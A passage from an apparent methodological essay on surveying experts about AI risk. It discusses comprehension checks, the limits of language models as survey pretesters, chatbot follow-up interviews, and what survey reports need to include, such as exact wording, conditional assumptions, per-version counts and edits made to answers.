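- Nothing, so the answer should include the chance that no system passes

Some people will pick the right answer by luck. If 80% choose it, and people who don't know guess evenly among the three options, only about 70% understood the question, because a third of the other 30% guessed correctly.

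The commenter also noted that people dislike feeling tested, which can affect how they answer later questions. Comprehension questions should therefore come after the estimates. Researchers shouldn't simply delete everyone who fails, since people who misunderstand a question about AI may also know less about AI or worry about it less. Publishing the results with and without these respondents shows whether excluding them changes the results.

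### Language models as testers

It would be much cheaper to try out wordings on language models than on people. The comparison with human respondents in Kauk's study is discouraging, although he wasn't testing wording. The models' answers to ESPAI's general extinction question varied far less than those of ESPAI's respondents:

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
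| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23 points |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

A pretest should reveal why some people write 0% and others 70%, but hardly any of the models gave such answers. The models' answers would also mislead anyone planning a split-sample experiment, because they vary much less than the researchers' answers. To detect a difference of 5 points, the sample-size formula gives 14 respondents per version with the models' standard deviation, but 332 with the researchers'.

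Kauk didn't instruct the models to answer as particular people, though doing so might have made their answers vary more. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites simulations built from long interviews with real people. The simulations predicted the interviewees' survey answers almost as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the paper also points out that most such evaluations use questions that people had already answered, often in published surveys, before the models were trained. A model may therefore be recalling results instead of interpreting the question. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newly written questions about hypothetical AI need a pretest, but they have no published results for a model to recall.

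A more promising use of language models is to interview people. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, built a chatbot that discusses a survey question in detail with each respondent after they answer it. The researchers then analysed the conversations, rewrote the question and repeated the process. They tried this on some of the most common survey questions and found large gaps between what researchers meant and what respondents understood. Respondents are unlikely to understand questions about hypothetical AI any better. Chatbots make it possible to run hundreds of interviews instead of ten, which is enough to estimate how common a misreading is.

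### What the report has to include

All this work is wasted if readers see only "Experts put the risk at 12%". Here is how a report might present the block, with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Assumption | Saw the question | Answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test by 2050 | None | 800 | 776 | 58% | 60% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | AI passes the test by 2050 | 800 | 752 | 12% | 5% |
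| Same | No AI passes the test by 2050 | 800 | 744 | 3% | 1% |
| Same | None | 800 | 760 | 9% | 4% |

The report should state the assumption beside every conditional number, in the headline and summary as well as the table. A reader who sees only the second row would overstate the unconditional risk by a third. Multiplying the printed averages won't exactly reproduce the last row, so the report should also give the average of each person's own calculation.

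The survey report also has to include the exact wording, including definitions, notes and answer options. FRI had to correct a description of its scenario results because the description left out what the panelists were predicting. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, only nine shared materials such as the questionnaire or interview guide, and two shared everything needed to repeat the study.

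Readers also need to know what respondents saw before each question. Grace reports that people asked only for the year by which an event has a 10% chance of happening consistently answer differently from people also asked about 50% and 90%. A report that prints only the 10% question would therefore omit part of what produced the answer. If the survey used several question orders or versions, the report should give the number of people who saw each one, and the separate results before the combined results.

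The table should have columns for how many people saw each question and how many answered it, because readers will otherwise guess at the reasons for missing answers. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, only about a quarter of respondents answered the extinction question with a 100-year limit, because the rest saw a different version. AI Impacts says this probably led some readers to think the rest had skipped the question. The table should also give separate counts for people who skipped a question, left the survey early or wrote words instead of a number, because someone who writes "never" has expressed an opinion, which may not be true of someone who left a blank.

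Survey reports also need to describe any changes made to the answers. Grace and colleagues, for instance, explain that they subtracted 2023 when respondents gave a year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, and that they changed "<20" to 20. The second change slightly raises an answer that the respondent had deliberately left open. This hardly matters in a survey of thousands, but readers can judge that only because the report mentions the change.
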